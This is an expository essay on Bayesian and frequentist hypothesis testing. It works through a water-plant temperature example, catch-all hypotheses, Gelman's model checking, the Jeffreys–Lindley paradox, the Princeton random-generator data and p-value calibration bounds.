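| Claim | No lump: prior | No lump: posterior | Lump on 150: prior | Lump on 150: posterior |
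|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Below 150 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Above 150 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Above 153 | 0.067 | 0.059 | 0.033 | 0.040 |

Without the lump, the analysis assumes the water isn't at exactly 150 and estimates how far from 150 it is, and in which direction. With the lump, it also tests whether there is any difference at all. The 0.96 and the 0.66 don't conflict, because they are answers to different questions. Aust and colleagues make the same distinction between tests of direction and tests of existence.

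The bottom row is less intuitive because the same readings slightly lower the probability of "above 153" without the lump and slightly raise it with the lump. Without the lump, the main alternatives are means near 152, which fit the readings better than means above 153 do, whereas with the lump the main alternative is 150, which fits them badly.

If the continuous prior is wide enough to be practically flat, the posterior is centred on 152 with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that the mean is below 150 is then 0.023, the same as the one-sided p-value, and the probability that it is above 153 is 0.16, the same as the severity of that claim. Reading a p-value as the probability of the null is therefore correct in one case, when the null is "150 or less" and the prior is flat, but it would be badly wrong for a null of exactly 150 with a substantial prior probability.

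One can avoid choosing between the two priors by asking about "practically 150" instead of "exactly 150". Under the continuous prior with a standard deviation of 2, the interval from 149.9 to 150.1 has a prior probability of 4.0% and a posterior probability of 1.8%. This is a fall by a factor of 2.2, which is also the Bayes factor against 150 in the analysis with the lump, so the readings count equally against 150 in both analyses. The difference is that the lump raises the prior probability of "practically 150" from 4% to about 50%. That is a strong assumption about the water plant, and the inspectors should have a reason for it, such as a thermostat designed to hold the water at 150.

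A posterior for the mean temperature doesn't show why the water is warm. In *Confirmationist and falsificationist paradigms of science*, Gelman points out that researchers who treat their own theory as confirmed when a 95% posterior interval excludes zero make the same leap as those who do so when p falls below 0.05.

### "Something else"

The six posteriors add up to 1 because the inspectors assumed that one of the six means was correct. Suppose they suspect that the manual's list is incomplete, since it skips from 152 to 154. They assign a prior probability of 0.1 to an unlisted fault and scale down the other priors so that they add up to 0.9.

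They now can't complete the first step of the calculation, because they don't know how probable an average of 152 would be under an unlisted fault. If the fault heats the water to 153, its posterior probability is 0.22, and that of 150 falls from 0.28 to 0.22. If the fault heats the water to 160, the readings practically rule it out, and 150 stays at 0.28. In both cases 152 remains about 1.5 times as probable as 150, because adding a hypothesis scales the probabilities of all the others by the same factor.

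Statisticians argued about this catch-all hypothesis in a discussion published in 1962, which Mayo reprints in *G.A. Barnard* (2017). George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to 1 only if one can list every hypothesis that might explain the data, and he thought nobody could. L. J. Savage, a leading Bayesian, answered that adding "something else" always completes the list, and that it will usually have a very small probability. Barnard asked what the probability was that a penny would come up heads given "something else".

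Savage gave an example in which leaving some hypotheses off the list does little harm. Someone who asks for the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal, assumes that it has one, but it might instead turn directly into vapour or soften gradually like glass. One can still use a thermometer reading to calculate the probability of each possible melting point, *if there is one*, without a prior for the other possibilities. Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, agreed. He said that all probabilities are conditional, and that if someone thinks of a brilliant new hypothesis tomorrow, one brings it in. He gave the unlisted hypotheses a prior of ε, the letter mathematicians use for a very small number. Barnard replied that "choice of letter has an emotional significance" and that ε could be anything up to 1.

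Barnard also worried about comparing results. Suppose two experiments on different pennies each give a probability of one third that the penny is unbiased, but the experimenters considered different lists of alternatives. Lindley said he would bet at 2 to 1 in both cases. Barnard answered that this made sense only if he knew that each list was complete. Egon Pearson, who was also there, suggested that Bayesians start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional, and "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

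Barnard's worry seems justified, because even a very improbable catch-all can matter a great deal. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, imagine a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion if the kitchen is careful and about 1 in 3,000 if it is careless. If she began with even odds, she should now favor the careless kitchen by more than three million to one.

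Then she wonders whether the test strips were contaminated, which would make every test positive. Suppose she would have given this only one chance in 1,000 beforehand. Its posterior probability is now 86%, and that of the careless kitchen falls from nearly 100% to 14%. The careless kitchen is still over three million times as probable as the careful one, but she can no longer infer much about the kitchen from that ratio.

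*Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) discusses when such hypotheses are safe to leave out. In the food inspector's case, both original hypotheses made the results very improbable, so a third hypothesis needed only a small prior to overtake them. At the water plant, 151 and 152 fit the average well, so an unlisted temperature with a prior of one in 1,000 could hardly change anything. But an unlisted explanation could still matter if it made the readings far more probable than any temperature does. For example, a clerk might have copied out the same invented figures for years.

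### Living with an incomplete list

Likelihoodists respond by giving up on absolute probabilities. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the problem in *Evidence and Evolution* (2008) with the measurements of starlight bending around the sun that Arthur Eddington reported in 1919. General relativity and Newton's theory each predicted a definite amount of bending. The hypothesis that general relativity is false makes no definite prediction, because it includes every rival theory, even those nobody has invented. Sober accepts posterior probabilities when both the priors and the likelihoods have an empirical basis, as they often do in medical diagnosis. For a theory like general relativity, he recommends comparing its likelihood with those of specific rivals.

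Barnard said much the same in 1962. He said that likelihood could give the odds of one hypothesis against another but not against "the rest of the universe", and that this was the only extra thing probability was supposed to offer. The drawback of Sober's approach is that the food inspector could report only that her results favoured a careless kitchen over a careful one, which would be true but still the wrong thing to tell the restaurant's owner.

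Mayo thinks we can do better without any catch-all. If a test severely rules out bending of less than some amount, she argues, it rules out every theory that predicts less, including theories not yet thought of. Similarly, if the inspectors can rule out a mean above 154, they can rule out any explanation that requires one. This is an advantage of asking about the mean before asking about causes, but Bayesians have it too, since if "above 154" has a low posterior probability, so does every explanation that implies it. Michael Lew also objected, in the comments on Mayo's post, that a severity calculated from a faulty model is no more useful than a posterior calculated from one, so contaminated strips would mislead Mayo as well as a Bayesian.

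Other Bayesians keep the catch-all but don't assign it a numerical probability. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested this in 1970, and Wenmackers and Romeijn formalized it in a system they call open-minded Bayesianism. In one version, the catch-all's prior, τ, and its likelihood are both unknown. Every posterior probability depends on both, so the food inspector can't calculate any posterior. But the unknowns cancel when she divides the careless kitchen's posterior by the careful one's, so she can still calculate that the careless kitchen is three million times as probable. In the other version, she leaves the catch-all out of the formulas and states all her probabilities as conditional on one of her named hypotheses being true.

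When she realizes that the strips may be contaminated, she splits this hypothesis off from the catch-all and gives it a prior as if she had thought of it at the start. She can then update that prior on the five results she already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same procedure for a newly discovered disease, which doctors remove from "some unknown disease" and add to the list of possible causes of a patient's symptoms.

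This seems an accurate description of what sensible people do, but it has a technical drawback. Under certain conditions, ordinary Bayesian updating is guaranteed to converge on the truth if the true hypothesis was on the list from the beginning. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's system loses this guarantee, and offers a modified system that keeps a version of it. Choosing a prior for a hypothesis after seeing how well it fits is also risky. The food inspector could reduce this risk by dipping a fresh strip from the same packet in clean water.

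### Gelman's alternative to choosing among models

Andrew Gelman uses Bayesian methods constantly but has little interest in the probability that a model is true. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue that in social science every model on the list is false, and that adding "none of the above" is a substantial correction. If the truth isn't on the list, more data typically shift posterior probability towards whichever listed hypotheses come closest to predicting the data. Those hypotheses can look increasingly certain even if they are seriously wrong about what the researcher wants to know.

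Gelman and Shalizi therefore want researchers to check whether a model fits the data, as well as compare it with other models. In a posterior predictive check, researchers draw parameter values from the posterior, use them to simulate new data sets, and see whether the real data look like the simulated ones. If they don't, the way they differ often suggests how to improve the model.

The posterior table for the water plant shows why this is necessary. The six probabilities depend on the readings only through their average. Suppose the 100 readings average 152 but have a standard deviation of 14 instead of the assumed 10. The table stays the same, so comparing the six means would not reveal the discrepancy. Simulating sets of 100 readings from the model would reveal it, because they would almost never be so spread out. If the inspectors then change the assumed standard deviation to 14, the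 standard error becomes 1.4 degrees and the posterior probability of 150 rises from 0.28 to 0.44.

Gelman and Shalizi give an example from Gelman's research on American elections. Gelman and his colleagues first fitted a model in which richer people were more likely to vote Republican, by the same amount in every state. Graphs of the model against survey data showed that it fitted badly, so they let the effect of income differ between states. They then found that rich and poor people's votes differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

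When two models both seem plausible, Gelman and Shalizi prefer to build a larger one that includes both. Political scientists have proposed, for instance, that people vote for the party closest to their views, or that they prefer parties that lean strongly in their direction. One could give the first theory a probability of 40% and the second 60%. Gelman would rather fit a model in which voters do both to some degree, and estimate how much of each they do.

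This resembles significance testing, since one can reject a model without having another to replace it. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), Gelman says that his goal is different. He already assumes that his model is false, so rejecting it would teach him nothing, but he wants to know where it fails. He argues similarly in *Analogy between (a) model checking in Bayesian statistics* (2024) that a ridiculous answer from a Bayesian analysis is useful because it alerts people to a problem with the model.

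His approach also has limits. Like any other analysis of the readings alone, it would miss a thermometer that is two degrees off. Some lists of hypotheses also consist of separate possibilities, such as which disease a patient has or whether a valve is open or shut, and estimating a mixture of those would make no sense. Gelman and Shalizi themselves allow that posterior probabilities of models can be useful for prediction if people don't take them too seriously.

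Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, accept much of this criticism but do not give up comparing hypotheses by their probabilities. Comparing hypotheses this way seems compatible with checking the model. The inspectors can use the posterior table to choose among the faults in the manual, and check the readings for signs that the manual or the model has left something out.

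## When a test rejects and a Bayes factor favours the null

With the manual's list of faults, the test rejected 150 when the average was 152, and the Bayes factor was 2.6 to 1 against 150. The two methods can also disagree. Suppose the inspectors have no manual and think a bad repair could leave the water many degrees too hot or too cold. They give the alternative a normal prior centred on 150 with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Since the alternative now includes means on both sides of 150, they use the two-sided p-value, which is 0.046, and still reject 150 at the 5% level. But the Bayes factor is about 1.4 to 1 in favour of 150.

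A ratio of 1.4 is very weak evidence. With enough readings, though, a result with the same p-value can have a Bayes factor of more than 100 to 1 for the null. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, after Harold Jeffreys, who advocated this kind of Bayesian test in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley, who published a paper on the conflict in 1957. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) discusses it for particle physics, where the null may be the standard model and the alternative may add a new force of unknown strength.

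### How a larger sample helps the null

For a normal mean and a normal prior centred on the null value, Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, gives the Bayes factor for the null as

√(1 + *k*) × exp[−(*z*²/2) × *k*/(1 + *k*)].

Here *z* is the number of standard errors between the average and the null value, and *k* is the square of the prior's standard deviation divided by the square of the standard error. At the water plant *z* is 2 and *k* is 10²/1², or 100.

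The square root measures how much more the average can vary under the alternative. If the mean is exactly 150, averages vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Under the alternative the mean varies too, so the standard deviation of the averages is √101, or about 10 degrees. A bell curve ten times as wide is a tenth as high at its peak, so an average of exactly 150 would be about ten times as probable under the null.

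The exponential corrects for the distance between the observed average, 152, and 150. That average is well out on the null's narrow curve but near the centre of the alternative's wide one, so the exponential multiplies the null's advantage of 10.05 by e^−1.98, or 0.138, which reduces it to 1.39.

If the number of readings grows while *z* stays at 2, the standard error shrinks, so *k* grows in proportion to the number of readings and the square root grows without limit. The exponential hardly changes, because *k*/(1 + *k*) is already 0.99 and can't exceed 1. A hundred times as many readings therefore make the Bayes factor about ten times as large. The p-value is 0.046 for all five results in the table.

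| Readings | Average | Share of the alternative that fits better than 150 | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 154 | 29% | 1.3 to 1 against 150 |
| 100 | 152 | 16% | 1.4 to 1 for 150 |
| 400 | 151 | 8% | 2.7 to 1 for 150 |
| 10,000 | 150.2 | 1.6% | 14 to 1 for 150 |
| 1,000,000 | 150.02 | 0.16% | 135 to 1 for 150 |

The third column shows why this happens. With 100 readings, only means between 150 and 154 fit better than 150, and they have 16% of the alternative's prior weight. With a million readings, only means between 150 and 150.04 fit better, and they have almost none of it. In every row, the data are still 7.4 times as probable under the best-fitting mean as under the null, but the Bayes factor averages over all the alternative's means, and with a million readings most of them fit very badly.

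Collecting more data still makes a false null easier to detect. If the true mean is 152, 10,000 readings will average about 152, which is 20 standard errors from 150, and both methods will give overwhelming evidence against 150. The table doesn't show this because its rows are separate experiments that happen to end with the same p-value.

Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and L. J. Savage made the point without a formula in a 1963 passage that Lopes and Polson quote. If the null is true, a test statistic falls between 1.96 and 2.58 about 2% of the time. If the null is false and every value between −20 and 20 seems about equally likely, the statistic falls between 1.96 and 2.58 only 1.55% of the time. A barely significant result is then slight evidence *for* the null, because a small effect should surprise people who expect any effect to be large.

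A stricter cut-off makes the conflict rarer without removing it. At 5 sigma, the Bayes factor favours the null only if the prior is more than about 270,000 times as wide as the standard error.

### A hundred million random bits

The Princeton Engineering Anomalies Research (PEAR) laboratory studied whether people can influence machines by thought. Volunteers stated beforehand whether they would try to make an electronic random event generator produce more ones or fewer. In 1987 Robert Jahn, Brenda Dunne and Roger Nelson published the results for 104,490,000 bits. The number of hits, or bits that went the intended way, exceeded half the total by 18,471. This is a hit rate of only 50.018%, but *z* is 3.6 and the two-sided p-value is 0.0003.

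Jefferys (1990), in *Bayesian Analysis of Random Event Generator Data*, objected that p-values for data like these "can grossly overestimate the significance of the result". (William Jefferys is not the Harold Jeffreys of the paradox.) He tested a hit rate of exactly 50% against a uniform prior, which makes every hit rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible. The calculation is short:

1. If the hit rate is exactly 50%, the probability of getting exactly the observed number of hits is about 1 in 8.8 million.
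2. Under the uniform prior, every number of hits from 0 to 104,490,000 is equally probable, so the probability is about 1 in 104 million.
3. The data therefore favour the null by about 12 to 1.

York Dobyns, a member of the Princeton laboratory, replied that the prior was absurd. In *On the Bayesian Analysis of REG Data* (1992), he pointed out that "if such effects were large, they would not be a subject of dispute". He recalculated the Bayes factor for alternatives that allow only small effects. The table gives three of his results and two others from the same calculation.

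| Hit rates under the alternative, equally weighted | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 12 to 1 for the null |
| 45.8% to 54.2% | 1 to 1 |
| 49% to 51% | 4 to 1 against the null |
| 50% to 50.024% | 316 to 1 against the null |
| 50.018% only | 685 to 1 against the null |

Dobyns also showed that the uniform prior gives different answers depending on whether one counts bits or series. The bits came in 87 series, and 56 went the intended way. Treating each series as a single trial, with a uniform prior on the success rate, gives a Bayes factor of about 5 to 1 *against* the null, although this discards most of the information. Dobyns took the reversal as a reason to distrust the test.

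A better explanation is that the two uniform priors are very different hypotheses. A series contained about 1.2 million bits, so even a tiny influence on each bit would make most series succeed. A hit rate of 50.018% implies success in about 65% of series, which is close to what happened. But a uniform prior on the hit rate for bits implies a 99.8% probability that practically all series would succeed or practically all would fail, and nobody believed that.

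Dobyns's last argument concerned error rates. Suppose the true hit rate is 50.02% and there are 150 million bits. Analysts who use the uniform prior and side with whichever hypothesis the Bayes factor favours will wrongly side with the null 27% of the time. Those who use a significance test with an alpha of 0.01 will miss the effect only 1% of the time. But if the hit rate is exactly 50%, the significance test gives a false alarm 1% of the time and the Bayesian rule about 0.002% of the time. Someone who thinks psychic powers very unlikely might gladly accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms.

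Dobyns seems right about the uniform prior, but his best figures are too generous to the alternative, because the range from 50% to 50.024% is the one that does best given the data, and nobody had proposed it beforehand. Sceptics can also accept his 316 to 1 and remain sceptical. If they started by giving psychic influence one chance in a million, they should now give it about one in 3,000. A low starting probability expresses their disbelief more sensibly than a uniform prior, which amounts to saying that any psychic influence would probably be enormous.

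Neither method shows why the hit rate was above 50%. According to Dobyns, calibration had shown only that the generator's own bias was below 0.02 percentage points, a limit slightly larger than the excess the laboratory reported. The argument against bias therefore rested on the design. Volunteers aimed for more ones about as often as for fewer, so a constant bias should cancel out almost completely. Jeffers (2006) argued in the *Skeptical Inquirer* that a close examination of the generator called the data into question. With 104 million bits, a very small fault would be enough for the test to reject the null.

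### How much evidence a p-value of 0.05 can provide

If the Bayes factor depends on the prior, one can look for the prior that does the null the most damage. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, propose a simple bound. For a p-value below 1/e (about 0.37), the Bayes factor against the null is at most

1 ÷ (−e × *p* × ln *p*).

This is about 2.5 to 1 for a p-value of 0.05, 8 to 1 for 0.01, and 53 to 1 for 0.001.

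One can derive the bound from how p-values are distributed. If the null is true, all p-values from 0 to 1 are equally probable, so their density is a flat line at height 1. If the null is false, small p-values are more common. A simple family of curves with this shape is *a* × *p*^(*a* − 1), where *a* lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller *a* puts more of the probability near zero. At a p-value of 0.05, the highest of these curves has an *a* of 0.33 and a height of 2.46. The height there is lower for a stronger effect, which would mostly produce p-values far below 0.05, and for a weaker effect, which would produce few p-values that small. The formula stops at 1/e because no curve in the family is higher than the flat line for p-values above that point.

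The bound applies only to a precise null, such as "the drug has no effect", and only to certain priors. With a p-value of 0.05, the largest possible Bayes factor against the null depends on what the alternative may look like:

| Prior under the alternative | Most evidence against the null |
|---|---|
| Normal, centred on the null value | 2.1 to 1 |
| Any symmetric prior with its peak at the null value | 2.4 to 1 |
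| Two values, equally far above and below the null | 3.4 to 1 |
| The single best-fitting value | 6.8 to 1 |

In the earlier example where only the manual's two mildest faults could occur, the Bayes factor was 5.9. This doesn't contradict the bound, which applies only to symmetric priors, because both faults made the water hotter. Berger and Sellke (1987) regard priors like those in the second row as "objective" when the two hypotheses also start out equally probable. They conclude that, with such priors, the null still has a probability of at least 0.30 when the p-value is 0.05.

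Sellke and his co-authors illustrate this with a simulation that uses counts rather than Bayesian priors on hypotheses. Researchers test a long series of drugs, half of which do practically nothing. Among the tests with a p-value very close to 0.05, at least 23% will be of useless drugs, however strong the other drugs are, and typically the figure is near 50%. For p-values close to 0.01, the minimum is 7% and the typical figure is near 15%.

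These counts are worse than those for all tests with a p-value *below* 0.05, where the minimum is only 4.8%, because that group includes many very small p-values. A researcher who gets 0.049 and reports "p < 0.05" therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is, by grouping the result with much smaller p-values that the study didn't produce.

In practice, "exactly zero" usually means "too small to notice". According to Berger and Delampady (1987), a point is a good approximation to a small interval if the interval extends no more than about a quarter of a standard error on each side. With 100 readings, "exactly 150" can stand for anything between 149.75 and 150.25, but with a million readings, only for values between 149.9975 and 150.0025. A point null is therefore hardest to defend in the large samples that make the paradox most dramatic.

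### A rule of thumb for published results

A bound doesn't give the actual Bayes factor, and it doesn't change with the sample size. Aust and colleagues recommend an approximation that does, based on Jeffreys's work from the 1930s. For a two-sided p-value of up to 0.10, the Bayes factor for the null is roughly

3 × *p* × √*n*,

where *n* is the number of observations. At the water plant this gives 3 × 0.046 × 10, or 1.4, the same as the full calculation. The agreement is so good because the rule assumes a unit-information prior, one that carries as much information as a single observation. A single reading has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, which is also the width of the inspectors' prior. For the Princeton data the rule gives about 9 to 1 for the null, near Jefferys's 12.

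The rule shows that the same p-value can be evidence for or against the null, depending on the sample size. A p-value of 0.05 favours neither hypothesis with about 44 observations, and favours the null with more. In the fuller calculation that Aust and colleagues prefer, a p-value of 0.01 is evidence of 3.7 to 1 against the null with 50 observations, but 3.6 to 1 for it with 10,000.

They list five assumptions:

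- The quantity under test is unrelated to the model's other unknown quantities, or the priors on those are vague.
- The estimate varies normally around the true value.
- The prior is smooth and gives some weight to values near the estimate.
- The data are much more informative than the prior.
- Nobody has adjusted the p-value for multiple comparisons.

In a comparison of two equal groups, the sample size *n* is half the number of people in each group, so a trial with 100 patients in each group has *n* = 50.

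Aust and colleagues tested the approach on 704 published t-tests, comparing the results of a longer formula that accepts other priors with those of a common default Bayes factor. The two differed by more than a factor of three only in very small samples, and Jeffreys thought errors of that size would seldom matter. The approach also did well on 39 comparisons of proportions. These checks show only that a reader can reproduce the default Bayes factor from a p-value and a sample size, not that the default prior suits a particular study.

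### Two Bayesians with the same data

Lovric shows that the choice of prior can change which hypothesis the data favour, even in small studies. Suppose 50 observations with a standard deviation of 1 give a *z* of 2. A Bayesian who uses a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.8 gets a Bayes factor for the null of 0.83, which favours the alternative. Another who uses a prior standard deviation of 1.5 gets 1.47, which favours the null.

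The direction changes at a width of 0.99, which Lovric calls the flip point. To find it, one sets the formula for the Bayes factor equal to 1, which gives

(1 + *k*) × ln(1 + *k*) = *z*² × *k*.

Lovric proves that there is exactly one such flip point whenever the average is more than one standard error from the null value. As the prior widens from zero, the evidence against the null grows to a maximum at *k* = *z*² − 1, then shrinks and eventually favours the null. At the water plant, the evidence against 150 is strongest, at 2.2 to 1, when the prior is 1.7 degrees wide, and the flip point is at 7 degrees. The readings would therefore count against 150 if the inspectors had expected errors of about 5 degrees, but in its favour if they had expected about 10.

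Bayes factors of 0.83 and 1.47 are both so close to 1 that neither Bayesian should conclude much, so Lovric makes the example sound more alarming than it is by describing the two as reaching opposite conclusions. With a larger *z*, the prior would also have to be much wider before the Bayes factor favoured the null. If *z* were 3, with 50 observations, it would have to be about 13 standard deviations wide.

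In a more troubling example of his, a trial with 5,000 observations has a p-value of 0.05. The Bayes factor for the null is 0.62 with a prior width of 0.05, 7.3 with a width of 0.71 (a common default), and 20.7 with a width of 2, a 33-fold range. Some of that range reflects real differences in what people expect, since an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is tiny and one of 2 is huge. But a researcher who adopts the default without thinking about the size of the effect does not notice that the choice of width has determined the conclusion.

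Making the prior extremely wide to seem neutral is worse. Lopes and Polson credit Maurice Bartlett with pointing out in 1957 that the null's advantage grows without limit as the prior widens, whatever the data. In estimation, a very wide prior leaves the result to depend almost entirely on the data, but here it spreads the alternative over values that nearly all fit the data badly.

*On Bayes factor functions* (Datta, Guha and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting the Bayes factor as a curve over a range of priors. The priors have peaks on either side of the null value, so each point on the curve corresponds to a typical size of effect. In the paper's example, 100 observations give a *z* of 1, which at the water plant would be an average of 151. The data favour 150 by about 20 to 1 over errors of around 3.2 degrees, more strongly over larger errors, and hardly at all over errors of around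 1 degree. Readers can use the curve to find the prior that matches the theory they care about, though it doesn't settle which prior is right.

### Why one-sided tests usually agree with posteriors

The paradox largely disappears if the inspectors ask whether the mean is above or below 150. George Casella and Roger Berger, in their 1987 paper, reconciled p-values with Bayesian evidence for one-sided tests. Aust and colleagues cite that paper for the rule, already seen with the flat prior, that the one-sided p-value (here 0.023) is approximately the posterior probability that the effect has the opposite sign. The table compares the one-sided question with the test of exactly 150, for an average of 152 and a standard error of 1.

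| Prior standard deviation | Bayes factor for exactly 150 | Posterior probability of "below 150" if the mean isn't exactly 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 0.45 | 0.037 |
| 10 degrees | 1.4 | 0.023 |
| 100 degrees | 14 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 degrees | 135 | 0.023 |

Widening the prior lowers its density near 152 but does not affect the null of exactly 150, which has no width. In a test of direction, both hypotheses are halves of the same prior, so widening it lowers the density of both equally and the effect cancels.

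Making the alternative one-sided isn't enough unless the null is also a range of values. If the inspectors keep exactly 150 as the null but move the whole 10-degree prior above it, the weight they had put on colder water goes to hotter water. The Bayes factor, which was 1.4 to 1 in favour of 150, becomes 1.4 to 1 against it. But with 400 readings and the same p-value, it is again 1.4 to 1 in favour of 150, and more readings at that p-value favour 150 even more strongly.

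The agreement also depends on the prior being symmetric around 150. If badly repaired systems of this type usually overcool the water, the posterior probability of "below 150" will be higher than the p-value.

### What the disagreement is about

When a test rejects the null and a Bayes factor favours it, frequentists tend to blame the lump of prior probability placed on the null. In *Excursion 4* (2018), a part of her book, Mayo argues that people who say p-values exaggerate the evidence often mean only that the p-value is smaller than the posterior probability of a point null whose prior probability was one half. They are judging p-values by a standard that frequentists don't accept. Mayo has also pointed out that Robert Kass, co-author of a leading paper on Bayes factors, later rejected them because they depend so strongly on priors, even in large samples.

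This is only partly an answer. The Bayes factor of 1.4 doesn't depend on the prior probability of one half, though it does depend on comparing a single point with a wide prior. In the drug simulation, many of the drugs with p-values near 0.05 are useless, and we can see this simply by counting them.

When a test and a Bayes factor disagree, many Bayesians blame the p-value. In *Sunday Bayes*, Etz quotes Berger and Delampady, who call it "sheer folly" to treat a p-value of 0.05 as significant evidence against a precise hypothesis. They also object to rejecting a value because it lies outside a 95% confidence interval, since being somewhat outside may not count much against a value there was special reason to believe in. They recommend reporting a Bayes factor with an interval, so that readers see both the evidence against the null and how large the difference might be.

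Others doubt that testing a point null makes sense. Edwards, Lindman and Savage, though Bayesians, wrote that testing a null nobody believes amounts to giving an unreasonably large prior probability to a very small region. In a 1982 article that Dobyns quotes, the statistician Glenn Shafer criticised the use of a wide prior under the alternative. People use a wide prior because they know little about the size of the effect, yet their ignorance then counts as strong evidence against the values that the data support.

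Much of the conflict comes from giving one name, "evidence against the null", to the answers to several questions. Patra and Jha, for example, separate the claim that an effect exists in some direction from the claim that one model predicts the data better than another. Consider the inspectors who took 10,000 readings and got an average of 150.2:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How often would an average at least this far from 150 occur if the mean were 150? | 4.6% of the time |
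| If the mean isn't exactly 150, is it higher or lower? | Higher, by 43 to 1 |
| How far from 150 could it be? | Almost certainly less than half a degree |
| Does exactly 150 predict the average better than a prior 10 degrees wide? | Yes, by 14 to 1 |

All four answers are compatible, and a frequentist and a Bayesian can agree on the arithmetic of each. The answers contradict each other only if someone reads the 4.6% as the probability that the mean is 150, or reads the 14 to 1 as evidence for 150 over 150.2.

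The choice of cut-off is still disputed. Choosing whichever hypothesis the Bayes factor favours, using the 10-degree prior, is the same as running a test whose alpha falls as the sample grows, from about 0.03 with 100 readings to 0.002 with 10,000 and 0.0002 with a million. With 10,000 readings, a test has much more power than it needs, so a frequentist could reasonably give up some of it by lowering alpha to reduce false alarms. Much of the paradox therefore comes from the habit of keeping alpha at 5% whatever the sample size.

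The two sides also can't calculate whether 150 deserves special treatment. If the plant has a thermostat that holds the water within a few hundredths of a degree of 150, an average of 150.2 fits a working thermostat better than a fault that typically shifts the temperature by 10 degrees. If the temperature drifts with the weather, nobody has reason to believe it is exactly 150, and the Bayes factor of 14 only shows that a false hypothesis predicted the average better than a very vague one.
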